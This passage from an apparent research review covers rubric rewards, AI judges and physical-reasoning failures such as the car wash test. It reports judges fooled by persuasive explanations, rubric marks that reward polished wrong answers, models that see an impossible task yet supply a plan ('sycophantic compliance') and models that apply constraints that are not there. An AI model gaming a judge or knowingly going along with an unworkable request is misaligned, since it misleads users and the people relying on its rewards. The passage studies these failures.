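The effect of easy marks is simplest to see in a single group. Suppose the problem is to find how far the pond's level falls when the 5 kg stone goes overboard. The answer is 0.1 mm, and all eight responses miss it. Some divide 5 litres by the area of the pond and get 0.17 mm, forgetting that the sunken stone still displaces 2 litres. Others conclude that the level doesn't change at all. Let the judge give each response half marks for reasoning and full marks for format, and let each incur the full length penalty. Every response then starts with 0.075 + 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.105, and only the marks for principle and unit differ:

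| Responses | Names Archimedes' principle | Right unit | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | Yes | 0.355 | +1.39 |
| Two | Yes | No | 0.255 | +0.28 |
| Two | No | Yes | 0.205 | −0.28 |
| Two | No | No | 0.105 | −1.39 |

The mean reward is 0.230 and the standard deviation is 0.090, so the two highest-scoring responses each have an advantage of +1.39. Both are wrong, and training makes them more likely. Their advantage is larger than the +1.29 that each correct answer received in the earlier group with three right answers. If one of them is "0 mm, because by Archimedes' principle the total displacement is conserved", training reinforces both the false conservation law and the mention of Archimedes' principle.

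Making the easy marks worth less wouldn't help. If principle and unit carried a tenth of the weight, the rewards in this group would differ by a tenth as much, but GRPO divides by their spread, so the advantages would be the same. The penalty for missing reasoning also cancels if it applies to all eight responses.

A correct response helps. If a response that earns full marks, for a reward of 0.93, replaces one of the bottom two, it gets an advantage of +2.50, and the two responses now at the top of the table drop to +0.09. The easy marks therefore dominate mostly where correct answers are missing, which is also where developers most want another source of signal.

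Such groups are common in real training. Lilienthal and colleagues reconstructed the groups from their logs and found that a reward for correctness alone would have varied within only 28% of Molmo's groups and 39% of Gemma's. With the full rubric, the reward varied within 89% and 95%. Correctness still accounted for the largest share of the variation in reward within groups, at 52% for Molmo and 63% for Gemma. The principle and unit criteria together accounted for 28% and 19%, and reasoning for most of the rest.

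### What the two models learned

On Molmo, the marks for everything except correctness went up. Between the first and last ten steps of training, the average mark for principle rose from 0.80 to 0.90, for unit from 0.70 to 0.86 and for reasoning from 0.38 to 0.50. Correctness stayed near 0.06. (These averages cover only responses in the required format.) Here is the share of test problems that the models got right, with the standard deviation between runs:

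| Training | Gemma 4 | Molmo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 ± 0.002 | 0.057 ± 0.005 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 0.049 ± 0.004 | 0.056 ± 0.002 |
| Format reward | 0.071 ± 0.041 | 0.045 ± 0.007 |
| Format and answer accuracy | 0.183 ± 0.033 | 0.085 ± 0.021 |
| The same, plus attention | 0.171 ± 0.012 | 0.097 ± 0.013 |
| Rubric | 0.178 ± 0.025 | 0.049 ± 0.043 |

On average, the rubric reward left Molmo slightly worse than it was without training, and much worse than the answer-accuracy reward did. Gemma did almost exactly as well with either reward.

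The average makes the Molmo result look much more certain than it is. One run scoring near zero and two scoring about 0.07 would give roughly the reported mean of 0.049 and standard deviation of 0.043. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is nearly the same on the other two physics tests, which also fits one run that failed at everything. The paper doesn't list the runs separately, so this is only an inference. If it is right, rubric training on Molmo sometimes failed completely and otherwise did slightly worse than training on answer accuracy, by less than the usual difference between runs, rather than steadily teaching the model worse physics. The scores also come from the "top-3" runs, while the logs cover six. If the team chose those three by score, the other three did no better than the failed one.

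The comparison with the untrained models is not quite fair either, because their prompt told them to give only the final answer, whereas the reward-trained models could reason first. This difference may explain some of Gemma's improvement. For Molmo, the format reward is probably a better baseline, and its 0.045 is about the same as the rubric's 0.049. The appendix also lists separate prompts for the rubric runs, which ask for a unit and a principle, so those runs may have differed from the accuracy-trained ones in more than the reward.

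Another experiment in the same paper suggests a reason why extra reward terms might hurt. The attention bonus seemed to help Molmo a little, so the team added random noise to the attention map before scoring it. Accuracy fell to between 0.034 and 0.050, well below the 0.085 that Molmo reached without any attention bonus. The team's explanation is that the noise made the reward vary in ways that had nothing to do with the quality of the response. Marks for principle and unit are not random, but once most responses earn them, the differences that remain may act in much the same way. (Scoring attention to random patches of the image worked about as well as scoring attention to the drawn parts, so the bonus probably didn't work by teaching Molmo where to look.)

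During Gemma's rubric training, average correctness among responses in the required format fell from 0.26 to 0.14, but the model's ability may not have declined, because the mix of responses being averaged also changed. Early on, many responses fail the format check and are left out of the average, and those that pass probably come more often from problems that the model finds easy. If, hypothetically, half of all responses passed at first and all of them passed at the end, correctness over all responses would have risen from 0.13 to 0.14. The rise in test accuracy to 0.178 also suggests that ability did not decline, though the change of prompt weakens this evidence.

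The mark for reasoning was more closely related to correctness than the marks for principle and unit. When partly correct answers are counted as correct, 23% of Gemma's responses with some credit for reasoning were correct, compared with 0.5% of those without. For Molmo, the figures were 10% and 0.5%. The gap was much smaller for the unit mark, with 7.7% of Molmo's responses correct when it was awarded and 4.3% when it wasn't. Within groups, the reasoning mark correlated with correctness at 0.64 for Molmo and 0.72 for Gemma, while the correlations for principle and unit ranged from 0.24 to 0.42.

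Part of this relationship is built in, because the judge gives all the marks in one call and its instructions tie correctness to reasoning. Even so, nine in ten of the Molmo responses that earned credit for reasoning reached a wrong answer. Some of that credit was surely deserved, since a good derivation can end in an arithmetic error. The logs don't show how much went to reasoning that only sounded right.

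### Other rubrics, other models

The failure on Molmo doesn't seem to be typical. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, researchers compared a final-answer reward with three rewards from AI judges. One judge gave each response a mark from 1 to 5. Another did the same but also saw a reference solution. A third followed a rubric written for the problem. These are the average scores on the PhysReason test problems:

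| Model | Untrained | Final answer | Judge, 1–5 | Judge with reference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.0% | 32.8% | 37.1% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 28.6% | 30.4% | 32.6% | 32.0% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.3% | 22.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 20.4% |

The rubric beat the final-answer reward on the largest Qwen model and lost to it on the other two. The simple judge beat the final-answer reward on all three, and again on a second set of problems, though sometimes by a fraction of a point. PhysReason has about 120 test problems, so one problem can move a score by 0.8 points, and most of these differences mean little. The results are still some evidence that AI judges don't generally push models towards fluent nonsense, since that should have made the simple judge do worse than the final-answer reward.

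Oddly, the judge did worse with a reference solution than without one on all three models and both sets of problems. Perhaps it marked down valid solutions that used a different method.

The researchers fine-tuned these models, unlike Molmo, on worked solutions before any reward training, so they probably produced correct answers more often. As in the group of eight, a few correct answers can be enough to keep the easy marks from setting the direction of the update.

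Mahmoud and colleagues found clearer harm in longer, open-ended answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, and compared the training judge's marks with those of three stronger models. When GPT-4o-mini judged the science answers, the share of its newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 63% to 75% during training. With GPT-oss 120B, the judge that Lilienthal and colleagues used, the share stayed between 19% and 28%.

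The judge erred by passing a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, crediting claims that the response only implied, or accepting statements on the right topic that didn't make the specific claim. On the pond question, a judge might pass a criterion that says the stone displaces less water on the bottom than in the boat just because the response contains the words "displaces" and "Archimedes".

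Even with better judging, training against a rubric could lower overall quality. In the medical run with GPT-oss, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when they compared the same responses without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness and lost 0.85 for factual correctness. Overall quality fell much less in the corresponding science run, by 0.31 points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and AI models made these overall comparisons, so a human expert might not agree with the size of the effect.

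They suggest that the rubrics' content is the cause. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise false or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. For the pond question, it is much easier to write "mentions Archimedes' principle" in a rubric than to anticipate that a model will invent a law of conserved displacement and write a criterion against it. A policy can therefore gain marks by adding claims and lose few when some of them are false. This evidence is correlational, because the team didn't train a model on rubrics with the weights changed.

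*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the weakness to the weighted sum, which lets a response offset a wrong answer with marks from other criteria. It proposes grouping the criteria into dimensions that must hold jointly. In the pond example, the strictest version would credit the principle and the unit only when the answer is right. The reward would then stop favouring the polished wrong answers, but all eight responses would earn the same reward, so the model would again learn nothing from the group.

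Rewarding only correctness and reasoning may be a compromise. Lilienthal and colleagues calculated from their logged responses that this reward would have varied within 87% of Molmo's groups and 94% of Gemma's, nearly as many as with the full rubric. It would also drop the marks that most responses already earn. However, they did not train a model on this reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out criteria at random during training so that the policy can't rely on any particular mark.

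### How well AI judges mark physics

With GRPO, a judge does damage when it ranks responses to the same problem wrongly, but its overall leniency hardly matters. Adding 20 points to every response leaves all the advantages unchanged, and so does compressing the marks evenly into a narrow range.

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI markers gave high marks even to solutions that a human would have scored near zero. ChatGPT-o3 agreed best with human markers, and although it also over-marked, its marks correlated with theirs at 0.83. Such marks might still be usable in a training run, though an examiner couldn't use them unadjusted. However, the AI markers saw three solutions at once, which may have made their marks more alike.

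Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, distinguish how leniently AI models mark from how well they rank students' work. They had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark physics work that people had already marked at Durham University. The rank correlation with human marks was above 0.6 on exam and textbook questions without a model solution, and higher with one. It was above 0.83 for plots that students make with code, but close to zero for essays. Showing the AI markers sample essays brought their average mark close to the human average but did not improve the ranking.

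The essay result is the most worrying for rubric rewards, because an essay has no final answer to check. But people also disagree about how to mark essays, which limits how closely any marker could match them. The study also had only 55 scripts of five essays each. The exam and textbook answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of current models.

Yeadon and colleagues also gave the AI markers false model solutions. The ranking held up, but the marks became less accurate, so the markers were relying on the solutions they were given instead of checking the physics. A wrong answer key like those Ansari and colleagues found would therefore probably mislead an AI judge as well as a matching program.

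The most favourable result comes from *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level problems. *PhysElite* averaged the marks of three strong models and compared them with human experts' marks on 800 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.06 in mechanics, 0.08 in electromagnetism and 0.12 in modern physics. In one disagreement, over how much explanation a step needed, the expert gave a thermodynamics solution full marks and the AI judges didn't. So capable judges can mark structured derivations quite well, although using three of them for every response in a training run would be expensive.

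Judging a video tests more directly whether a model notices impossible events, because there is no derivation to follow. In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired 150 real videos with 150 generated ones that start from the same frame but break the laws of physics, for example by letting an object float or vanish. They asked each model whether the events looked real and why, and people checked the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all of the real videos correctly but only 41.3% of the impossible ones. GPT-4o correctly judged 84.7% of the real videos and 32.7% of the impossible ones.

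An open model, LLaVA-NeXT, called 90% of the impossible videos plausible when it had to label each video as plausible or not. After Motamed and colleagues trained it to follow the paths of objects, it correctly rejected 84% of the impossible videos, but it also rejected 43% of the real ones. Its average accuracy across the two groups rose from 54% to 71%, so it had become better at telling them apart. But most of the change came from a shift from accepting nearly every video to rejecting many. If its judgements were used as a reward, they would penalise many physically plausible videos.

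Newer judges do somewhat better. In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected over 12,000 human ratings of generated robot videos and trained a judge called WorldPhyReward on most of them. It agreed with people on 73.7% of 1,400 held-out ratings, compared with 71.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 66.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The ratings were balanced, so random guessing would have matched about half of them. Its total physical score for each video had a correlation of 0.62 with the human total. WorldPhyReward was weakest on its two most physical criteria: whether objects move and rest as gravity and support require (65.8%), and whether contact causes the motion that follows it (69.5%).

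It did somewhat better at choosing between two videos made from the same instruction, matching people's preference in 39 of 50 pairs, and in 38 of 50 when the videos came from generators it hadn't trained on. Chu and colleagues have not yet used it as a reward, so nobody knows how reliable it would remain once a generator was trained against it.

General-purpose judges may also have a consistent bias. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of generated videos from 459 people and report an overall relative bias of 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.3% for a small judge trained on those ratings. GRPO would remove a bias that was the same for every video, but the bias would matter if the judge missed some physical faults more often than others.

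### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

An AI judge that can't fully check an answer may rely on the explanation, much as the human raters did. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using 14 judges and questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges saw the picture, the question and a proposed answer, but no reference answer. The researchers kept the proposed answer fixed and changed only the accompanying text.

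On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when given no explanation, 29.7% when given a plain justification, and 28.6% when given step-by-step reasoning. Arguments written with persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain ones, and the more rhetorical techniques worked no better than the rest. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the answer more than a third of the time once given a plausible explanation.

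Explanations also reduced the share of correct answers the judges rejected, from 23.3% to about 12%. The judges became more willing to accept answers in general, with no clear change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

To mislead the judges, an explanation had to support the particular answer. Generic filler written like an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning copied from another question made them much stricter. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, although Luna was misled on a separate set of questions. Warning the judges, or having them solve the problem first, helped only to a limited extent, and how much varied between models.

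A policy samples both clumsy and smooth defences of the same wrong answer, and a judge that accepts only the smooth ones would train it to write more of them. This leniency would cancel out if every response in a GRPO group had an equally plausible explanation. A reference answer should largely keep the leniency from affecting the mark for correctness, but it helps less with the mark for reasoning. Developers also often have no reference for the open questions that led them to use rubrics.

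Even a small effect can matter. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), researchers added persuasive language to mathematics solutions without changing the mathematics. GPT-4o was the least affected of the judges tested, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. Suppose eight wrong pond answers are identical except that four include such language, and those four score 4% higher. GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the judge had given the four full marks and the others zero.

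## Confident wrong advice on everyday physical questions

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) describes a question that a Mastodon user posted in February 2026 and that soon spread. The user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, missing the unstated constraint that the car has to be there too.

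The models gave tidy reasons for their wrong answers. Jo put a 100-metre version of the car wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under several prompts and sorted the wrong answers. About 70% treated it purely as a matter of distance, and about 20% added that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. The other 10% mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One of these said the user could drive through the wash bay on arrival.

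### How models and people answered

Opper, a company that gives developers access to many AI models through one service, ran a much larger test. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 42 of the 53 models chose walking on a single try. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models), 15 were right some of the time, and 33 never were. Opper also had the survey company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them chose driving. Only seven models chose driving more often.

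Two of the models that correctly recommended driving on the first try, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, gave a strange reason. They argued that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In the ten later runs, Sonar made the same argument every time but concluded that the user should walk. A reward based only on the final answer would give Sonar's first response 1 and the other ten 0, although the reasoning hardly changed.

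Results for newer models are mixed. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) reports 51 runs from May 2026, one for each model and setting, and 21 of them failed. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. GPT-5.5 passed only with its thinking mode on. GPT-5.4 failed both ways, and in thinking mode it called driving 100 feet to a car wash "how a joke starts". Single runs are weak evidence, though, as Opper's repeated runs showed. In Opper's later, undated poll of 50 models, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes still went to walking.

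The question has also become a poor test because models may have read about it. Marina Danilevsky, a scientist at IBM, says in IBM Think's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* that it has "been learned". In another Opper poll, Sonar Pro justified taking the car by citing the car wash test itself. There seem to be no published results for the models released in autumn 2026, and a correct answer from one of them to this exact question would be weak evidence of physical reasoning.

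### The car shifts the answer but doesn't settle it

Someone who understands why the car has to be there will say "drive" at any distance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used this to test seven open models. They tried 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, in the car wash question and in a similar question about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. They did not let the models write anything. Instead, they read off the probabilities of the two answers and calculated

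$$s=\log p(\text{walk})-\log p(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. Here are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Coffee at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance with "drive" for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

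For a coffee 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B puts the odds in favour of walking at about 4,400 to one. The odds drop to about 130 to one if the errand is washing the car. Changing the errand therefore shifts the odds by a factor of more than 30, but the model still overwhelmingly favours walking.

In all seven models, the score fell with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for the coffee shop, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The car wash lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. The models therefore weigh the constraint against distance, when the constraint should determine the answer. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for driving to a petrol station and a tyre shop.

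GPT-OSS-120B gives the right answer at every distance, but only because it scores walking barely above driving even for a coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift is enough to change its answer to driving. Its score for the car wash still depends on the distance, as it does in the models that fail.

These scores measure which answer a model leans towards before it writes any reasoning. Models that reason first may do better, as GPT-5.5 did in Horrocks's test. *BrainBench* (2026), which tests models on similar brainteasers, finds that extended thinking helps only modestly and worsens results in some categories.

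### Pairs that differ by one fact

If a model can answer the car wash question correctly just by favouring driving, a test also needs questions where driving is wrong. For example, the user might be going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that checks whether the car needs to be there will say "walk", while one that favours driving will still say "drive".

Li and colleagues' first set of such questions, called HOB, covers several sorts of hidden constraint. When the constraint applied, 14 models were right 84.2% of the time on average. They did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, averaging 61.5%. For other constraints, such as a load too heavy to carry or a shop that doesn't offer the service, they averaged between 82% and 93%. But the versions with and without the constraint often also differed in wording and length, which made them hard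 to compare.

The researchers therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ by only a few words. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the reason to drive. Five people judged each version. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in both versions, and if that action differed between the two.

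Let $p_A$ be how often a model chooses the cautious option, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ how often it chooses that option when the constraint is absent. The model's selectivity is

$$S=p_A-p_R.$$

GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 91.6% of trials where the constraint applied and in 30.6% of trials where it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.61. A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100% on an ordinary test of hidden constraints, but its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0. These are the scores for all ten models and the human raters:

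| Model | Cautious option, constraint applies | Cautious option, constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
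| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Every model applied constraints that weren't there more often than it missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, which would put it first on an ordinary test, but it came fourth in selectivity. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to do better than the human raters, and its lead was slight. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

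The original failure also persists. When an object had to be at the destination, the models chose the cautious option 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other constraint. GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. On average, the models said "drive" 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

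Always advising people to drive can be a reasonable precaution, because driving to buy a gift card wastes only a little petrol, while walking to wash the car wastes the whole trip. But the habit is poor evidence of physical reasoning, and a reward could easily teach it by accident. If a developer trained a model on questions where a hidden constraint always applied, a final-answer reward would score always driving as highly as understanding why the car has to be there. The training set would need versions of each question with and without the constraint to distinguish the two.

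Rubric rewards have a related problem. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses whose correctness they already knew. When the rubric contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, the judge graded all 480 correctly. When it also described the constraint from the original version of the scenario, the judge marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to versions without that constraint. Using such a rubric as a reward would train a model to apply constraints that aren't there.

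### Requests that nobody could carry out

In the car wash question, at least one of the options works. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests where nothing the user proposes can work, but which include many numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. In one request, a landscaper has to carry 300 kg of sand 120 metres in a funnel, with at most 8 kg per load and a charge of 8 yuan per trip, and wants to finish within an hour. The plan fails because the sand would run out of the hole in the bottom of the funnel. A model could still correctly calculate that the job takes 38 trips, costs 304 yuan and, at the walking speed given, needs four workers.

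Other requests involve using a compass in a strong magnetic field, studying the day after tomorrow to raise an exam score released the day before yesterday, or paying at a supermarket with game tokens. Only 359 of the 1,145 are mainly about whether a tool or setting is physically suitable, like the funnel and the compass. An AI judge gave each response one of five labels:

| Label | What the response does |
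|---|---|
| Strict Pass | Identifies the impossibility straight away and declines, with a sound reason |
| Sycophantic Compliance | Recognises the problem early but supplies the plan or calculation anyway |
| CoT Hijacked | Starts on the numbers and notices the problem only later |
| Hard Fail | Supplies the plan without raising the problem |
| Refusal | Declines without showing any understanding of the problem |

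("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.)

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest avoidance rate of the 12 models, identifying the impossibility and declining 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 reached 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. On requests where a tool lacks a necessary property, such as the one about the funnel, GPT-5.5 did best at 52.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 30.3%.

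These rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Wu and colleagues tested each candidate request on strong models, kept those that made a model fail, and rewrote those that a model handled too easily. They say the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses. The models they used for this selection included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also among the 12 tested, so the ranking may be slightly unfair to them.

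Models sometimes noticed that a task was impossible and still supplied a plan. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of all its responses. Wu and colleagues also report that it supplied a plan in 86.2% of the cases where it recognised the problem, but they leave out the cases where it recognised the problem and declined. With those included, GLM-5.1 noticed the problem in about 78% of its responses and supplied a plan in 44.0 ÷ 78.1, or 56%, of them. The same calculation gives 17% for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with the reported 53.1%.

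Even these lower figures may include some good advice. A response that pointed out the hole in the funnel and then planned the trips for a bucket would be more useful than a bare refusal, but the judge's instructions give little guidance on how to label it.

### Whether the models know better

Wu and colleagues took the cases in which four models had noticed the problem but still complied, and asked those models about the underlying fact without the prices and distances. The models gave correct and sound answers in 90% to 97% of the cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task's framing suppresses knowledge the models already have.

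That is probably right for these cases, but the test was easy. The models had already mentioned the problem in their original responses, so it would have been surprising if they hadn't known about it. The test would be more informative on cases where a model never raised the problem, but Wu and colleagues didn't repeat it on those.

In Jo's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash in all 20 trials without a system prompt. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up question is a strong hint, but it doesn't contain the answer, so the model must have had the information that a car can't be washed from a distance.

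Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for this knowledge inside two open models. A simple classifier could detect whether a hidden constraint applied from a model's internal activations, with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied the activations from a prompt that stated the constraint into the model's processing of a prompt that left it unstated. This moved Qwen3-14B's score towards the correct answer by 6.4, on the same logarithmic scale as the distance test, but barely changed GPT-OSS-20B's score (−0.07).

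So GPT-OSS-20B may register the constraint without using it. But the classifier's accuracy may be partly due to differences in wording. The researchers started from the HOB scenarios, whose two versions differ in length by about ten words on average.

### Whether prompting helps

If models have the relevant knowledge, the right instruction might get them to use it. Wu and colleagues asked models to check first whether the tools and conditions could work, and to stop if they couldn't. GLM-5.1's avoidance rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to state the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, and its score on the car wash question rose from 0 to 17 out of 20. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct responses, and in terms of the person in the other three.

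Li and colleagues found almost no such benefit on their pairs. They asked four models to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions lowered its selectivity by 0.04, because it applied absent constraints more often. Another prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable, reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 without changing its accuracy when the constraint applied.

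The studies measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem. Every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that called every request impossible and gave a plausible reason would get a perfect score. Jo likewise never tried a version of the question where walking was the right answer. Their prompts could have made the models better at spotting real problems, or just quicker to suspect one. Wu and colleagues' prompt also told the models to stop once they found a problem, which changes how a model responds to the impossibilities it notices, even if it notices no more than before.

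Prompting may still help, despite the paired results. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions raised the share of HOB questions it answered correctly in all ten attempts, from 71.8% to 82.4% when the constraint applied and from 58.9% to 70.9% when it didn't. A general shift towards caution would have lowered the score when the constraint didn't apply. Li and colleagues can't say which difference between HOB and CORE-100 explains the conflicting results, and HOB's grading is less reliable when the constraint is absent.

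The answer format may be part of the reason. In CORE-100, the answer goes on the first line. If that format stayed in place when a model was prompted to list conditions first, a model without a separate thinking stage would have had to choose an answer before writing any of the list. The largest effect of any prompt was on DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, and that effect was harmful.

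Jo's *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports the same problem in a real product. With the four-step prompt alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials. With the same four steps inside the 60-line system prompt of an interview coaching app, whose other instructions included leading with specifics, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One response from a separate manual test opened with the wrong advice, "Short answer: Walk", and recommended driving only at the end, after working through the steps and concluding that the car had to be there.

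### What might cause the bad advice

Patterns in the training text explain the distance results fairly well. People usually write about walking 50 metres and driving 50 kilometres, so a model could learn in pretraining to choose by distance. That would give the car wash and the coffee shop similar curves even without reward training.

Salient numbers may make this worse. In SaliTrap, models avoided the trap less often when a request contained more numbers. But Wu and colleagues compared different requests instead of adding numbers to the same ones, so the requests with more numbers could have been harder for other reasons. HOB makes a better comparison by testing strong, medium and weak versions of the misleading cue in each of 19 scenarios. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium and 84.3% with the weak. This shows that the cue matters, but "50 metres" is both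 a prominent number and a phrase people associate with walking, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two misleads models.

Ambiguity in the question explains little of what the models do. Some people blame the question because it never says where the car is, and more than a quarter of the people Rapidata asked chose walking. But the models usually justify walking by the short distance, fuel and the environment, not by the car already being at the car wash. When Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the car was parked in the driveway at home, it still recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials. The raters of CORE-100 nearly always agreed on what to do, yet the models missed over a quarter of the constraints that resembled the one in the car wash question.

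Reward training could contribute by favouring helpful compliance. A rater who doesn't think about the hole in the funnel will probably prefer a transport plan to a refusal to give one, and the label "Sycophantic Compliance" hints at a similar explanation. The effect could be substantial. With the reward gap of 0.24 and β of 0.1 from the earlier example, preference training would add 2.4 to the log-odds of walking, which is as much as the car wash subtracts in Qwen3.5-27B and more than it subtracts in GPT-OSS-20B.

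On the car wash question, though, raters would probably favour the correct answer, "drive". If 71.5% of them preferred it, a reward model would score it 0.92 higher than "walk". Reward training could then cause harm only by generalising badly, for instance if it rewarded quick, efficient plans on many other questions that had no hidden constraint. Pretraining could also explain the compliance in SaliTrap, because a request full of distances and prices looks like a school exercise, which is usually followed by a calculation.

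All of these studies tested finished models, and none varied the reward used in training. There also seems to be no published comparison of the same model before and after post-training on questions like these, so the role of reward is unproven. Horrocks found that DeepSeek R1 failed in April 2026 and passed in May, while Mistral's new default model failed in all three of its modes after its predecessor had passed in two. These differences between versions are weak evidence about reward, because outsiders don't know what the companies changed.

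The distance test would be a good way to find out whether reward training causes the error. It needs only the probabilities of two words, so it also works on a pretrained model. Researchers could run it after pretraining, after fine-tuning on examples and after preference training. If the pretrained model already favoured walking to the car wash as strongly as the finished one, reward training would not be the source of the error. If the shift towards driving shrank during preference training, the reward would be the most likely cause.

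## Plausible plans for machining and robot tasks

A plan for making a metal part must meet many hidden constraints, compared with one in the car wash question, and few people outside a workshop could spot them. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, published in April 2025, Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also machined prototype rocket engine parts, tested models on such a plan. He showed them a small brass part and asked for a detailed plan to make it with a lathe, which spins the workpiece against a cutting tool, and a mill, which moves a spinning tool over a clamped workpiece. The part is a rod about 5 mm thick and more than ten times as long, with delicate threads. It has flat faces and threaded holes near one end and a small hole across the other. Karvonen says most machinists would consider the job routine.

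Most models of the time misread the picture, so they failed before physical reasoning mattered. Claude 3.7, GPT-4.5 and o1-pro missed obvious features or described holes that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, so its plans best show what goes wrong when a model has more or less understood the picture.

### Why the plans would fail

Gemini usually suggested holding the part in a collet block, a metal block with a sleeve that tightens around one end of the rod. The plan was to machine the flat faces at the free end, then turn the block 90 degrees and drill the cross-hole. But the cross-hole belongs in the end that the sleeve is gripping. The sleeve turns with the rod, so it still blocks the drill from reaching the brass.

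The plans also ignored how easily a thin rod bends. If a tool pushes sideways with force $F$ on the free end of a rod that sticks out by a length $L$, the end moves by

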